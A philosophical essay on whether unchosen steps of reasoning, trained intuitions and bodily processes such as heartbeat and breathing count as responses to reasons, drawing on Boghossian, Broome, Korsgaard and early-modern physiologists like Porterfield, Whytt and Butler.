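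Richard Holton, reviewing the pair's later book *In Praise of Desire*, thinks their argument clearly has something to it but calls it "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents have several defences left. The obvious step to challenge is step 2. People drum their fingers for no reason, so perhaps a first deliberation can also start for no reason. That would stop the regress at its beginning, but the person deliberating would still have to get from one thought to the next, which raises the same problem.

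### An umbrella, line by line

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, takes as his example someone who recalls that it rained last night, combines this with the knowledge that rain means wet streets, concludes that the streets are wet, and chooses her shoes accordingly. A slightly longer case makes it easier to look at the joins. A woman is about to walk to the station, and thinks:

1. The sky over the hill is black.
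2. When the sky there is black, it usually rains.
3. So it will probably rain.
4. If it rains and I have no umbrella, I'll get wet.
5. I don't want to arrive wet.
6. So I'll take the umbrella.

Every line is conscious, and she could say each of them aloud. She may have decided to look out of the window, but she didn't decide that the sky would look black. Line 2 simply came to mind, though she could as easily have remembered a picnic on the hill. She went from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 without asking whether they supported it. She also didn't decide to turn from the weather to the state of her clothes. Line 6 is a decision, but she didn't decide to make it. Broome notes that such a step often happens on its own. Someone who comes to believe that she ought to take a break from work may just find herself intending to, though sometimes she has to reason herself into it.

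Suppose she stops after line 2 to ask whether a black sky really makes rain likely. She recalls that it rained the last five times the sky was black, and concludes that it does. She has now deliberated about the step to line 3, but in doing so she took another step, from those five times to her conclusion, without deliberating about it. She could examine that step too, or any other, but she can't examine all of them, because each examination adds new steps.

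### Recognising a reason as a reason

In *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle*, McAninch (2014) reconstructs the exchange in which Peter Railton turned the regress against Korsgaard's demand that people step back from their impulses. Korsgaard uses Nagel's example of a man who has been conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His belief and desire cause his action but don't make sense of it. Conditioning him to use a drinks machine instead would make his behaviour sensible without making *him* any more rational. She thinks he must himself recognise that the belief and desire give him a reason, and act because of that recognition.

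Suppose a woman wants more satisfying work and believes that a new job would provide it. Korsgaard requires her also to recognise this as a reason to look for one. Railton objects that this recognition might just happen to her, as the desire did. To rule that out, she would need to recognise a reason for recognising it. Railton would rather give up the requirement. "A certain blindness enables us to see," he writes. He thinks the agent is the whole organised system of her beliefs, emotions and desires, with no manager inside who has to approve what it does.

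In later work, Korsgaard answers that certain principles are constitutive of what they govern. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, because houses are for shelter. Similarly, someone who didn't even try to take the means to her ends wouldn't be acting at all. So the woman who wants a new job needs no further reason to follow that principle, and the series of recognitions stops there.

McAninch replies with a dilemma. If following the principle means recognising that one's conduct fits it, the regress resumes. If it doesn't, then people can be guided by something without reflective recognition, and there is no longer a reason to demand such recognition from the woman who wants a new job. A defender could say that basic principles are a special case. But Korsgaard worried that behaviour might fit a reason by luck, and a person's judgements could fit a principle by luck too. This seems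 a good answer to anyone who shares her worry.

McAninch tries to keep part of the Kantian picture by looking at how we respond when somebody challenges us. Robert keeps putting off a visit to the doctor and tells himself he is too busy. His spouse, Sam, tells him he is afraid of bad news. Robert sees that this is true and that it's a poor reason, so he makes the appointment. The fear was his reason all along, though he had never recognised it, and Sam was right to hold him answerable because disowning the fear changed what he did. Frank is in the same position and also disowns his fear, but he can't bring himself to go. McAninch says Frank is irrational but not answerable for staying away. This is close to the weaker reading of Korsgaard, on which the mark of reason is openness to reflection. That reading doesn't start a regress, because a person can be open to reflection without performing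 any further act.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian asks what distinguishes inference from one thought merely causing another. The black sky might make the woman think of a wet holiday in Wales without her inferring anything. He proposes the taking condition, under which a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. She can meet this condition without deliberating about whether to draw the conclusion.

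If "taking" means believing, as is natural to suppose, and the woman's belief that lines 1 and 2 support line 3 has to help her reach line 3, then that belief looks like another premise, and the Tortoise will want it in the notebook. Requiring such a belief may also be too demanding, since a small child who hears the chimes and concludes that the ice-cream van has come probably has no beliefs about what supports what. Kietzmann, in *Inference and the taking condition* (2018), discusses both problems and proposes that taking is an aspect of what it is to believe something, rather than a separate belief.

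Boghossian favours the view that reasoning is following a rule. That also threatens a regress, because someone who had to consult the rule would have to work out what it required in the present case. Following Wittgenstein, he has accepted that people must follow some rules "blindly", without any thought that this is what they should do. Some unconscious part of the nervous system could do the consulting instead, but Boghossian rejects this option because he is interested in reasoning in which a person is, or can become, aware of why she moves from one belief to another. Wright (2012) thinks that he is right to reject it if we keep the taking condition, but concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, would drop it too, because he thinks it can't account for all the knowledge that people gain by inference. Boghossian has not conceded,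 and in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) he was still developing the view that inferring is something the thinker does.

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, offers what looks like the most promising way out. He says that to follow a rule is to act on a disposition both to do something and for doing it to seem right relative to the rule. Seeming right consists largely in being ready to change one's mind if a check goes badly, and is neither a feeling nor a second judgement. If someone asks you for nine sixes, you may say "fifty-four" without thinking, but you recognise that you could be wrong, and you could check by taking six from sixty. If you say "fifty-four" when asked to pick a number at random, there is nothing to check.

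This avoids the regress because the reasoner needs only a standing readiness to check, and no check has to occur. It also explains how a step that nobody decided on can still be something a person does. The woman inferred rain from the black sky blindly, in the sense that she did so without a thought directing her to, but she endorses the inference and would withdraw it if she found a mistake. Broome thinks that she thereby implicitly takes her premises to support her conclusion, so the taking condition is true. She doesn't need to think that she *ought* to draw the conclusion, just as someone who avoids the cracks in the pavement is following a rule but may well think there is no reason to follow it.

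On this account it is hard to say whether the doctor reasoned her way to her worry about the child. She is ready to give up the worry if a second look reassures her, which counts in favour. But Broome also requires a reasoner to be able to tell one rule from another, so that a step seems right by a particular rule, such as the rule of multiplication. The doctor has no rule in mind, unless "judge how ill children are" counts as one.

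### Undecided steps and unconscious ones

The regress shows only that not every step of reasoning can be decided on or licensed by an earlier conscious step. A step can still be conscious without an earlier step doing this. When the woman concludes that it will rain, she may be fully aware of drawing that conclusion and of the black sky as her ground for it. This awareness starts no regress as long as it is part of the step and doesn't have to come before it. So the argument can't prove that any step of reasoning is unconscious. A defender of the narrow view can hold that all reasoning is conscious, even though it ultimately rests on steps that no earlier conscious step decided on.

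The evidence for unconscious processes is found elsewhere, such as in the way "forty" comes to mind when someone asks for eight times five. Broome accepts that processes below the level of the person determine what seems right to someone, just as they determine how someone's fingers move when signing a letter. This is as true of a written proof as of a hunch. It is compatible with the narrow view, which concerns the steps a person takes, because those steps can have hidden causes.

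Arpaly and Schroeder also hold that undeliberated responses to reasons are very common, and that deliberation is a valuable but occasional tool. The regress shows only that some such responses must exist. The claim that they are common depends on examples, such as someone who walks into a dark room and switches on the light so that she can see. It also doesn't follow that these responses belong to reason. According to the synopsis of *In Praise of Desire* on the bookseller Powell's website, Arpaly and Schroeder use "reason" for the power to deliberate, and deny that this power is the basis of acting for reasons. They accept something like the narrow view's definition, and conclude from it that reason matters less than people think.

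An unchecked step can still be a mistake, as it was when someone concluded that Jane had drunk a beer. Some people have nonetheless drawn the more drastic conclusion that if the last step always goes unchecked, any piece of reasoning is as good as any other. Peirce attacked an argument of this kind in his 1903 Lowell lectures.

Defenders of the narrow view can no longer object that a trained intuition comes without our deciding to have it. The doctor did not decide to be worried, but the woman with the umbrella did not decide to find rain likely either, and her reasoning is ordinary. If the lack of a decision excluded the worry, it would exclude line 3 as well. A defender who wants to keep line 3 and leave out the worry has to find another difference, most likely that the woman can see what her conclusion rests on and the doctor can't.

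## Are heartbeat and digestion the habits of a reasoning mind?

If a step of reasoning can be a person's own even though she never decided to take it, perhaps her pulse can be too. Between 1680 and 1878, several physicians and one novelist argued that it is, most of them by appealing to habit. Theirs is the widest view of reason. Their argument fails at only one point, and the rest of it is stronger than its reputation suggests.

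### The blow that never lands

These writers were mainly attacking Descartes, who denied that the soul keeps the body alive. He limited the soul to functions that come with self-conscious thought and left the rest to the body's machinery. In *Metaphysics and Physiology*, the historian John P. Wright (1989) calls this position "function dualism" to distinguish it from Descartes's better-known claim that mind and body are different substances.

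Hermann Boerhaave, who taught medicine at Leiden in the early eighteenth century, turned function dualism into medical doctrine. He told his students that the essence of the mind is "to be conscious, or to think". He compared the body to a watch with the heart as its mainspring, and the heart beats whether a person is asleep or awake. Boerhaave even thought that a physician could ignore the patient's mind when treating mental illness, because the mind would recover once the body did.

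Like Descartes, he used the blink to show that the body can act without the mind. A friend says that he is going to pretend to hit you in the eye, and asks you not to shut it. You believe him and try to keep it open, but the lids close anyway, and you are not aware of any effort to close them. Both men concluded that the body's mechanism must have closed the lids.

Boerhaave had more trouble explaining absent-minded walking. He held that the voluntary muscles stay at rest unless the will directs them. Yet people walk while thinking about something else, and on waking they sit up and arrange their limbs as usual without any conscious command. Boerhaave said that the muscles then work from habit alone, which hardly fits his claim that they need the will. But if the mind does move the walker's legs, it does so unconsciously, and then the blink doesn't prove much about the mind either.

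Someone can accept that the mind has unconscious operations without believing that it controls the heartbeat. In 1678, the Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth rejected Descartes's equation of thought with consciousness because it implied that we are always conscious, even when asleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth* (2021), he attributed the processes of life to "plastic nature", a force that God uses to organise living things for a purpose. Because it is only a faint copy of a mind, it is unaware of what it does and makes mistakes. So Cudworth thought that digestion serves a purpose, but not that the person digesting has reasoned about it.

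### A resolution never to stop

The French anatomist Claude Perrault went further in 1680. Wright (2011), in *Ideas of Habit and Custom in Early Modern Philosophy*, explains that Perrault thought the soul was spread throughout the body, so it ought to know the body's parts better than it knows anything else. Yet nobody knows how her own stomach digests a meal. Perrault explained this by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. The soul knows an action clearly and distinctly while learning it, but only in a confused way, without attention, once it has mastered it. This leaves the soul free to look for food and avoid danger. He called the movement of the heart a proof of the power of habit. In his view, an animal has practised this movement for so long that it has formed a resolution never to interrupt it.

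Georg Ernst Stahl, a professor of medicine at Halle, reached a similar view by thinking about purpose. *La relación organismo-mecanismo* (Duchesneau, 2012) reports his example of wind piling sand into hills, which have a shape that nothing aimed at. A clock has a purpose, which its maker gave it from outside. A living body also has a purpose, but Stahl thought the agent that arranges it is inside it. He identified this agent as the soul, which builds, runs and repairs the body and holds off decay. In 1701 Stahl also published a tract on the difference between reason and reasoning (listed in Cheung, 2008, *Regulating Agents, Functional Interactions, and Stimulus-Reaction-Schemes*). He could presumably say that the soul digests food rationally without reasoning about it.

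Later historians were scornful of this view. Charles Daremberg, writing in 1870, thought that Stahl had gone back to the infancy of medicine, when people saw a god behind every natural event. Demarest, Regier and Wolfe consider this unfair in *Animism and Its Discontents* (2021). Older physicians had explained life by spirits, but left it unclear whether these were material and whether they acted intentionally. Stahl wanted to make these distinctions clear.

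Stahl's colleague Friedrich Hoffmann had a better answer than Daremberg's. He agreed that the body is intelligently arranged, but he attributed the arrangement to God, who designed the body to circulate its blood, digest its food and fight disease through its own structure, with no intelligence at work inside it. Leibniz approved, and argued against Stahl that the body follows its own laws of change, which run parallel to the laws of the soul, so the soul doesn't have to direct the body. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* notes that he thought minds were conscious of only a small part of their own states, so his quarrel with Stahl did not depend on Boerhaave's equation of mind with consciousness.

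Hoffmann's reply seems decisive against any argument from purpose alone. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, but an engineer did the thinking. Anyone who replaces Hoffmann's God with natural selection doesn't need even an engineer. To show that the heartbeat is the work of a person's *own* mind, a defender of the widest view needs evidence that the person's mind has ever been involved in it.

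### The newborn's full attention

In an essay on eye movements, published in two parts between 1735 and 1737, the Edinburgh physician William Porterfield argued that practice can make a chosen movement impossible to avoid. Our eyes turn together, so we can't point one to the left and the other to the right. Porterfield says infants can do this for a while, but they discover that using both eyes together helps them judge distances, and they choose to do so. After enough practice, they can't do anything else. He later called this a "moral necessity" and compared it to that of an honest man who finds it impossible to do something dishonest, but who is still free even though everyone knows what he will do.

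Porterfield explained blinking in the same way. He thought the mind had long ago formed a habit of protecting the eyes, and that it still acts on this habit when the lids close. Trying to keep them open is a separate, weaker act of the same mind. As evidence, he cited reports of Roman gladiators who could face a blow without blinking, though their eyes were built like everyone else's. He thought their courage had kept them from forming the habit of shutting their eyes at every trifle.

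Porterfield then extended the argument to the heart by comparing control of it to a child's learning to walk. At first walking takes up the child's whole mind, and the child falls over if its attention slips. Later it walks easily while worrying about something else, but the walking is still its own act. Porterfield thought that a newborn's mind is similarly occupied with its heart and stomach, which are difficult to govern because it has had so little practice. In his view, this is why newborns sleep so much. As the internal work gets easier, the baby wakes up and takes an interest in the world. Its mind still runs the heart but no longer needs to pay attention to it.

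The argument depends on two claims. The first is that an action can remain a person's own after she has stopped noticing it, and even after she has lost the ability to do otherwise. The second is that the heartbeat was once an action she attended to.

Porterfield supported the claim about the heart with the case of a Colonel Townshend. Close to death, Townshend sent for the physician George Cheyne and told him that he could suspend his vital motions at will, appear dead, and then come back to life. Cheyne and two other physicians agreed to watch. After half an hour or so they could find no pulse and assumed that he had taken the experiment too far. Then his pulse and consciousness returned. Cheyne, who published the case in 1733, went away "confounded and puzzled". Porterfield thought that nobody could explain it without allowing that the mind presides over the vital motions, so that Townshend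 could control his heart as the gladiators controlled their eyelids.

Porterfield also argued more generally that friction eventually stops any machine, so the heart could not keep going for a lifetime by mechanism alone. Something else had to keep supplying it with motion, and he thought this was the mind. But a machine can keep running despite friction if it takes in fuel, and the body gets fuel from food.

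### Commanding the heart

In lectures of 1740, Andrew St Clair, who taught Boerhaave's system at Edinburgh, challenged any philosopher who believed that the mind runs the body to make his own heart beat faster or slower by willing it. Wright remarks that Porterfield and Cheyne seem never to have taken up the challenge.

Porterfield could have said that failing to control the heart would prove nothing, because adults can't turn their eyes in different directions either, though he thought they once could. But then no such failure would count against his theory, and he would have to rely heavily on Townshend.

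William Cullen, who lectured on physiology at Edinburgh from 1766, believed the story but explained it differently. People can't change their heartbeat by willing it to change, but they can call to mind something that frightens or angers them, and the heart responds to the emotion. Cullen suggested that the colonel had slowed his heart by recalling an object of fear. Descartes had already said something similar about emotions. Nobody can stop being afraid by deciding to, but a frightened person can think about the reasons for believing that the danger is small. An actor who weeps on stage by remembering a funeral does not control her tear glands as she controls her hands. People who learn to change their pulse with modern biofeedback may also be doing it indirectly. Even if Townshend had stopped his heart directly, that wouldn't show that his mind had kept it beating until then, just as stopping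 a pendulum with a finger doesn't show that the finger had kept it swinging.

Robert Whytt, who held the Edinburgh chair between St Clair and Cullen, made the best objection to Porterfield in 1763, using Porterfield's own examples. Habit makes an action easy and may limit what we can do, but it does not put the action wholly beyond our control. I can't turn my eyes apart, but I can decide where to look and how quickly. A man who walks without thinking can stop walking. Whytt knew of no voluntary muscle that had become completely involuntary through habit alone. The heart and the gut seem to be completely involuntary, which is evidence that they were never voluntary.

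### Feeling without reasoning

Whytt didn't go back to Boerhaave's view, however. He thought the mind moves the heart, but as something that feels rather than something that reasons.

Part of Whytt's case was that the mechanical explanations did not work. According to Boerhaave, blood filling the heart's upper chambers squeezes the nerves that serve the lower ones. The lower chambers then go slack and fill with blood, which releases the nerves, and the lower chambers contract again. Whytt pointed out that some of these nerves don't run through the place where the squeezing is supposed to happen. Also, if you tie a nerve and then untie it, the muscle recovers too gradually to contract in time for the next heartbeat.

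He also noticed that muscles do not respond to prodding as springs would. A light touch with a needle makes a muscle contract more violently than a much harder blow with something blunt. Acid makes it contract, but milk doesn't. An inflamed stomach will throw up even the mildest food. Whytt thought this made sense if the muscles could feel. On his view, blood returning from the veins irritates the heart, and the mind contracts the heart to get rid of the irritation. We don't notice the sensation because it is usually gentle and we have had it since birth.

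He denied that any of this involves reason. To act rationally, he said, a person has to compare alternatives and choose between them, and she can't compare ideas without being aware of them. He thought the mind has no choice about the heartbeat and reacts to the blood as necessarily as a balance tips towards the heavier side.

Porterfield objected that if the mind has no aim here, chooses nothing and prefers nothing, we gain nothing by saying that the *mind* does it. This seems right. Whytt had in effect described a reflex, and historians remember him chiefly for his work on reflexes. He found by experiment that the spinal cord controls reflexes in a frog's legs. He also found that a newly beheaded frog doesn't at first respond when its toes are hurt, and he attributed this to the greater pain of losing its head.

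### Hearts without heads

Whytt collected cases of organs that kept moving after an animal's death or injury. A viper's heart had beaten for three days after the viper lost its head, and a tortoise's for six months after the tortoise lost its brain. These cases are hard to explain for anyone who thinks the mind runs the heart. Porterfield said that short-lived movements of this kind could be purely mechanical. Whytt replied that if mechanical causes can keep a heart beating for six months, they can presumably do so for a lifetime.

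Whytt proposed that the soul remains for a time in the separated parts, feeling without being conscious, much as an oyster might. The Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller, a former pupil of Boerhaave, thought this absurd. He removed the intestines of a small animal and cut them into four or eight pieces. Every piece moved, and each responded separately when he irritated it. Was there a soul in each of them? "A finger cut off from my hand", he wrote, "has no connexion with me". Haller concluded that muscle has its own power to contract when irritated, and that the heart's own structure causes its motion. Whytt answered that the anatomist's knife can't divide an immaterial soul. This was true on his assumptions but didn't explain how one soul could act in eight separate pieces.

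Haller and Cullen also objected to the idea that the mind does many things at once without noticing. Haller held that it can have only one thought at a time, since someone who tries to look closely at two objects judges neither well. Cullen agreed, and thought that a sensation without consciousness was almost a contradiction. On this view, a mind that is reading a newspaper can't also be running the heart, the lungs and the stomach.

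But the limit Haller describes applies to attention. We cannot infer from it what the mind can do without attention unless we assume that the mind does nothing without attention, which is the point in dispute. People can choose their words while stepping round puddles. Cullen's stronger objection was that the internal organs respond to new stimuli at once, without learning. Someone who swallows an emetic for the first time vomits as promptly as someone who has taken it before.

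### The pianist's dinner

In *Life and Habit* (1878), the novelist Samuel Butler tried to explain how our organs can be so good at things we have never practised. He claimed no scientific value for the book and said he meant only to entertain, but his argument is in some ways the most careful version of the widest view, which counts even heartbeat and digestion as habits of a reasoning mind.

Butler starts with a pianist, who may strike four or five thousand notes in four or five minutes while chatting to a friend. If the piece is a fugue in four parts, he follows four trains of musical thought at once, which is a good reply to Haller. Afterwards he remembers hardly any of the notes. If someone interrupts him, he may have to go back to the beginning of the phrase. Yet each note once took conscious effort. Butler infers that we are conscious of knowledge only while it is imperfect, so someone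 who knows a thing perfectly is no more aware of her knowledge than someone who doesn't know it at all.

Butler then puts other skills on the same scale. Most pianists learn to write before they learn to play, to read earlier still, and to walk and talk before that. Butler thought that the older the habit, the harder it is to observe oneself doing it or to stop halfway. Digestion comes further along the scale. He asks whether there is anything in it "different in kind" from playing a difficult piece on the piano. A man digests his usual dinner as a matter of course but may fail to digest unfamiliar food, just as a pianist would be at a loss if he had to play in gloves.

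Butler noticed that our control over our bodies seems to follow the order in which our ancestors acquired their abilities:

| Abilities | When our ancestors acquired them | Our awareness and control |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, upright posture, arts and sciences | After they became human | Most |
| Eating, swallowing, breathing, seeing, hearing | Before they were human | Less |
| Digestion and circulation | While they were still invertebrates | Least |

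He thought this was too regular to be chance. It also gave him an answer to Porterfield's open question of when a baby could have learned to run its heart. The circulation is regular within an hour of birth, and Butler could find no other case of anyone doing something so intricate without practice. He concluded that the baby must have practised in the persons of its ancestors. By this he meant that parent and child are a single continuing being, and that the child remembers what it did in its earlier lives. He distinguished this from the usual idea of the inherited experience of the race, because he thought one creature's experience could no more help another than one man's dinner could nourish his neighbour. In his view, a chick in the egg grows a horny tip on its bill to break the shell because it has been in an egg many times before.

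Whytt's objection to Porterfield applies here too. Butler admits that a pianist can stop playing whenever he likes, and sixty years of playing will not take that power away. The habits we can watch people acquire become harder to observe, but they stay under control, unlike the heartbeat. Butler has to assume that practice over many more lifetimes would remove that control, though practice over one lifetime never does.

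He also sets too low a standard for knowing how to do something. He writes, "What *is* to know how to do a thing? Surely to do it," and concludes that a baby knows how to circulate its blood, but the same reasoning would imply that a river knows how to reach the sea.

### What later physiology settled

The heartbeat starts in the heart itself. A small group of pacemaker cells in the wall of the right upper chamber produces a regular electrical signal that makes the muscle contract. Nerves from the brain speed this rhythm up or slow it down, but they don't create it, so a viper's heart can keep beating after its head is cut off, and a transplanted heart beats in the recipient even though the surgeon has cut its nerves. In a human embryo, the heart begins to beat about three weeks after conception, before there is a brain that could attend to anything.

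So Porterfield's claim about the newborn is false, and so is Perrault's version of it. No one has ever had to concentrate to keep her heart beating, and Haller was broadly right about where the cause of the heartbeat lies.

Butler's appeal to ancestral practice is no more convincing. Ancestors could have passed on their practice only if offspring inherited what their parents had learned, and skills generally aren't inherited this way. A pianist's daughter still has to learn to play. Biologists have found some cases in which a parent's experience affects its offspring, but they explain the heart by natural selection acting on inherited differences. Animals whose hearts worked well left more descendants, without any need for practice. Selection also explains much of the pattern in Butler's table. An animal that had to remember to keep its heart beating would die the first time it was distracted,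 whereas speech would be useless to someone who could not choose what to say.

The claim about walking is more plausible, although Porterfield ignored a rival explanation. Locke had suggested in 1700 that repetition wears a smooth path in the nervous system, so that an organist's fingers can follow a familiar tune while his thoughts are elsewhere. But such a path wouldn't show that the playing is no longer the organist's own act, because deliberate movements depend on the nervous system too.

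If that is right, Boerhaave's blink proves less than he thought, since an action can perhaps be a person's own even when they can't help it. The doctor's worry about the feverish child also isn't like her pulse just because it came without her choosing it. Years ago she examined sick children slowly, one sign at a time, while someone more experienced corrected her. Her worry grew out of that deliberate practice, whereas Porterfield had to invent a similar history for the heart.

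## What separates bodily regulation from responding to reasons?

Years of practice shaped the doctor's worry and not her heartbeat, but this isn't enough to show that the worry responds to reasons. A guitarist's calluses also come from years of deliberate practice, and they don't respond to reasons. So we also need to know what a process does now. Responding to a reason means believing or acting because of a consideration that counts in favour of the belief or action, in such a way that the response would change if the consideration did. A good test would show which processes do this without assuming beforehand that the doctor's worry does and her heartbeat doesn't.

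### Warnings and digestion

One old test of whether a part of us responds to reasons is whether talking to it helps. Aristotle, in *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*, the first book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, describes a part of the soul that causes nutrition and growth. Embryos have it as well as adults, it works best during sleep, and it has no share in reason. The desiring part can listen to reason and obey, though it isn't rational in the way a mathematician's thinking is. In a weak-willed person it resists reason, like a paralysed limb that goes left when its owner means to move it right. People warn, admonish and encourage one another, which Aristotle takes as evidence that the desiring part can listen, but they don't try to influence digestion this way.

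He leaves the choice of words open. We can call the desiring part non-rational but say that it shares in reason, or we can say that reason has two parts, one that thinks and one that listens as a child listens to its father. The doctor's worry fits either description, since it may fade if the mother mentions that the child has missed his nap and is always like this afterwards.

Words affect digestion too. Telling a man halfway through dinner that you picked the mushrooms yourself and are fairly sure they're safe may upset his stomach. So the test has to separate remarks that change something by giving a reason from remarks that change it in some other way.

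### Asking why

Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from two others. If I say that the cafeteria has chips today and you ask why, you may want my evidence, such as the sign I saw. If the lights go out and you ask why, you want a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man walks out of a lecture and you ask him why, in Anscombe's sense, you want his reason, perhaps that he needed coffee.

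This last question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary. Anscombe saw that "involuntary" is as hard to explain as "intentional", so she turned to how people know about their own movements. You know that your legs are crossed without looking or inferring it from a tingle in the knee. You don't know in this way that your gut is squeezing food along. A leg that jerks as you fall asleep is a closer case, because you know at once that it moved but don't know as directly what made it move.

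The answer doesn't have to be a good one. Anscombe accepts "for no particular reason" and "I don't know why I did it", both of which would be very odd replies to a question about one's gut. She also points out that a person can know what she is doing under one description and not under another. A pianist may not know that she is bending her fourth finger until someone asks why, but she knows why she is playing the fugue. As with the typist, a change of plan would change what her fingers do, whereas her heart speeds up when she climbs the stairs, whatever her reason for climbing them.

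The test has problems as a definition. Speaks points out that people who deceive themselves act intentionally without knowing why, as Robert did when he put off seeing his doctor. And a dizzy woman can know directly that she is falling, and that dizziness is the cause, without falling intentionally. Speaks also suspects that Anscombe has the order of explanation backwards, and that my walking to the fridge intentionally explains why I know without looking that I'm doing it. If he is right, we can use her question to sort the clear cases correctly, but not to explain what makes them different.

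### The pupil and the lamp

Harry Frankfurt looked for the difference in what guides a movement while it is happening. As the light fades, a woman's pupils widen and she reaches for the lamp. Both movements serve a purpose, and both are adjusted as they happen. But she guides her hand, whereas the widening results from what Frankfurt called a "local process going on within the agent's body". Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, illustrates the difference with anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand carries out complex actions that she doesn't recognise as her own. The hand's movements are purposive and more complex than a pupil's, but she isn't guiding them.

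It is harder to say what makes guidance the person's own. If we describe a mechanism inside her, we seem to have described another process in one part of her and left her out. Philosophers call this the problem of the absent agent.

Guiding one's own movements is also not enough for responding to reasons. Frankfurt's scale of agency runs from a spider spinning its web to a person casting a vote. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his spider in the same way. The spider controls its own legs as it crosses a table, whereas a person who sneezes or blinks is usually passive. But the spider presumably isn't weighing considerations. So Frankfurt's distinction excludes the pupil's movement, but we still need to know what the woman with the lamp has that the spider lacks.

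### How blood pressure corrects itself

The best case for putting bodily regulation inside reason is that it corrects errors. Physiologists call the maintenance of steady conditions in the body homeostasis, and it works mostly by feedback, in which the result of a process acts back on the process. Blood pressure is a good example:

1. You get out of bed, and gravity draws perhaps half a litre of blood into your legs and belly.
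2. Less blood returns to the heart, so the heart pumps out less, and the pressure in the arteries falls.
3. Nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and the neck arteries react to stretching. The walls now stretch less, so the endings fire less often.
4. In response, the brainstem sends fewer of the signals that slow the heart, and more of the signals that speed it up and narrow the small arteries.
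5. The pressure rises, the walls stretch again, the nerve endings fire more often, and the brainstem's response dies down.

The body's adjustment to standing up takes a few seconds, and most people notice nothing unless it is slow and they feel faint. It involves a standard, a departure from it and a correction. Peirce thought that reasoners differ from machines in being ready to find and correct their own faults, but this loop also corrects a fault every time a person stands up.

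Still, the reflex corrects only one quantity, and it relies on a signal that can be misleading. *Physiological Sympathetic Activation Reduces Systemic Inflammation*, a study of rats, used a technique that lowers the pressure in the part of the neck arteries where these nerve endings lie, and the endings respond as though pressure had fallen everywhere. Conversely, if a man has oversensitive nerve endings, a tight collar can press on the artery and slow his heart, and he may faint even though his blood pressure was normal. People can be misled too, but someone who receives a forged letter can notice that the postmark is wrong, because she can compare it with other things she knows. The man's knowledge that his collar is tight doesn't change the reflex, though he can act on that knowledge by wearing a looser one.

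The standard the loop uses can also go wrong. If a person's blood pressure stays high for long enough, the nerve endings adapt, and the loop begins to counteract any fall from the new level. The loop cannot detect that this level is bad for her arteries. But a doctor could tell her, and she might then take tablets, which work partly against her own reflexes.

### The candidate's pounding heart

A bodily feedback loop can depend on what a person believes. A student waiting outside an exam hall has a pounding heart because she believes that her exam is about to start. When she learns that it is tomorrow, her heart slows. Because her heartbeat changes when she learns that her belief is false, it seems to pass the obvious test for responding to a reason.

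But suppose she also learns that a pounding heart will make her hand shake and lose her marks. This is an excellent reason for her pulse to slow, but learning it will probably make her pulse faster. Her beliefs about the exam affect her heart only by frightening her. The fear can be reasonable or unreasonable, and if the exam doesn't matter, a friend can sensibly tell her not to be afraid. Once she is afraid, there is no further question of whether her heart has good grounds for pounding. Similarly, the alarm of the man with the mushrooms responds to a reason, but his stomach responds only to his alarm.

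Like the heart, the doctor's worry doesn't respond to every reason. If she learns that worrying will spoil her afternoon, she will worry just as much. But that is the wrong kind of reason for a judgement. Judgements respond to evidence, and actions respond to whatever makes them worth doing. The doctor's worry changes when she learns that the child has missed a nap, and the pianist plays more softly when she learns that the neighbour is ill. It is hard to think of any kind of reason that the heart responds to in this way.

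We also can't require that the response always change. A man who goes on believing that black cats bring bad luck, whatever anyone shows him, is irrational, and a test that put his belief outside reason would make irrationality impossible. What matters is whether a failure to change is a failure on his part. We can reproach the superstitious man for keeping his belief. In Boerhaave's example, you blink even though you fully believe that your friend won't hit you in the eye. You have no belief to give up, so nobody would call you stubborn for blinking.

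| | Does "why?" apply? | Does the person guide it? | Does it change when its reason turns out to be bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | No | No | No |
| Heartbeat | No | No | Only by way of an emotion |
| Blinking | Only if she blinks on purpose, say as a signal | Usually not | Only if she blinks on purpose |
| Breathing | When she takes it over | When she takes it over | When she takes it over |
| Pianist's fingers | Yes, as part of playing the piece | Yes | Yes, for example when she learns of a misprint in the score |
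| Doctor's hunch | Yes, as "why do you think so?" | Not its arrival, but she decides what to make of it | The judgement should; the feeling may linger |

The hunch fits the columns least well because Anscombe and Frankfurt designed their tests for actions, whereas a hunch comes to a person. The last column is the most useful of the three because it applies to both judgements and actions.

### Two ways to breathe

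Breathing is the hard case because the same muscles work under two kinds of control. While you sleep, your brainstem keeps the rhythm going. When you swim under water, you hold your breath for a reason, and you would breathe again if that reason disappeared. Until the urge to breathe becomes too strong, your control is direct, whereas the student can change her pulse only by doing something else.

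It seems best to classify individual breaths rather than breathing as a whole. A singer's breath before a long phrase is a response to reasons, like the movements of a pianist's fingers, while a sleeper's breath is bodily regulation, like changes in pupil size. Most waking breaths go unnoticed and are closer to the sleeper's. We could take control of them, but that doesn't make them something we do, just as a ball's rolling off a table isn't something I do merely because I could stop it.

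Congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a very rare condition also called Ondine's curse, shows what happens when automatic control of breathing fails. It is associated with mutations in the PHOX2B gene. Patients lack the normal response to rising carbon dioxide, and when they fall asleep they breathe so shallowly that they need a ventilator. Yet most of them breathe almost normally while awake. Tremoureux, Raux and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Supplementary Motor Area Keep Patients with Ondine's Curse Syndrome Breathing*, looked for the reason by recording electrical activity from the scalps of seven patients and eight healthy volunteers. In healthy people, a slow change in the signal appears before an in-breath when something makes breathing difficult, and it resembles the change that precedes a voluntary movement. All seven patients showed it while sitting at rest with music on,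 but only one of the eight volunteers did. Apparently the patients' cortex, the outer part of the brain, partly makes up for what the brainstem can't do.

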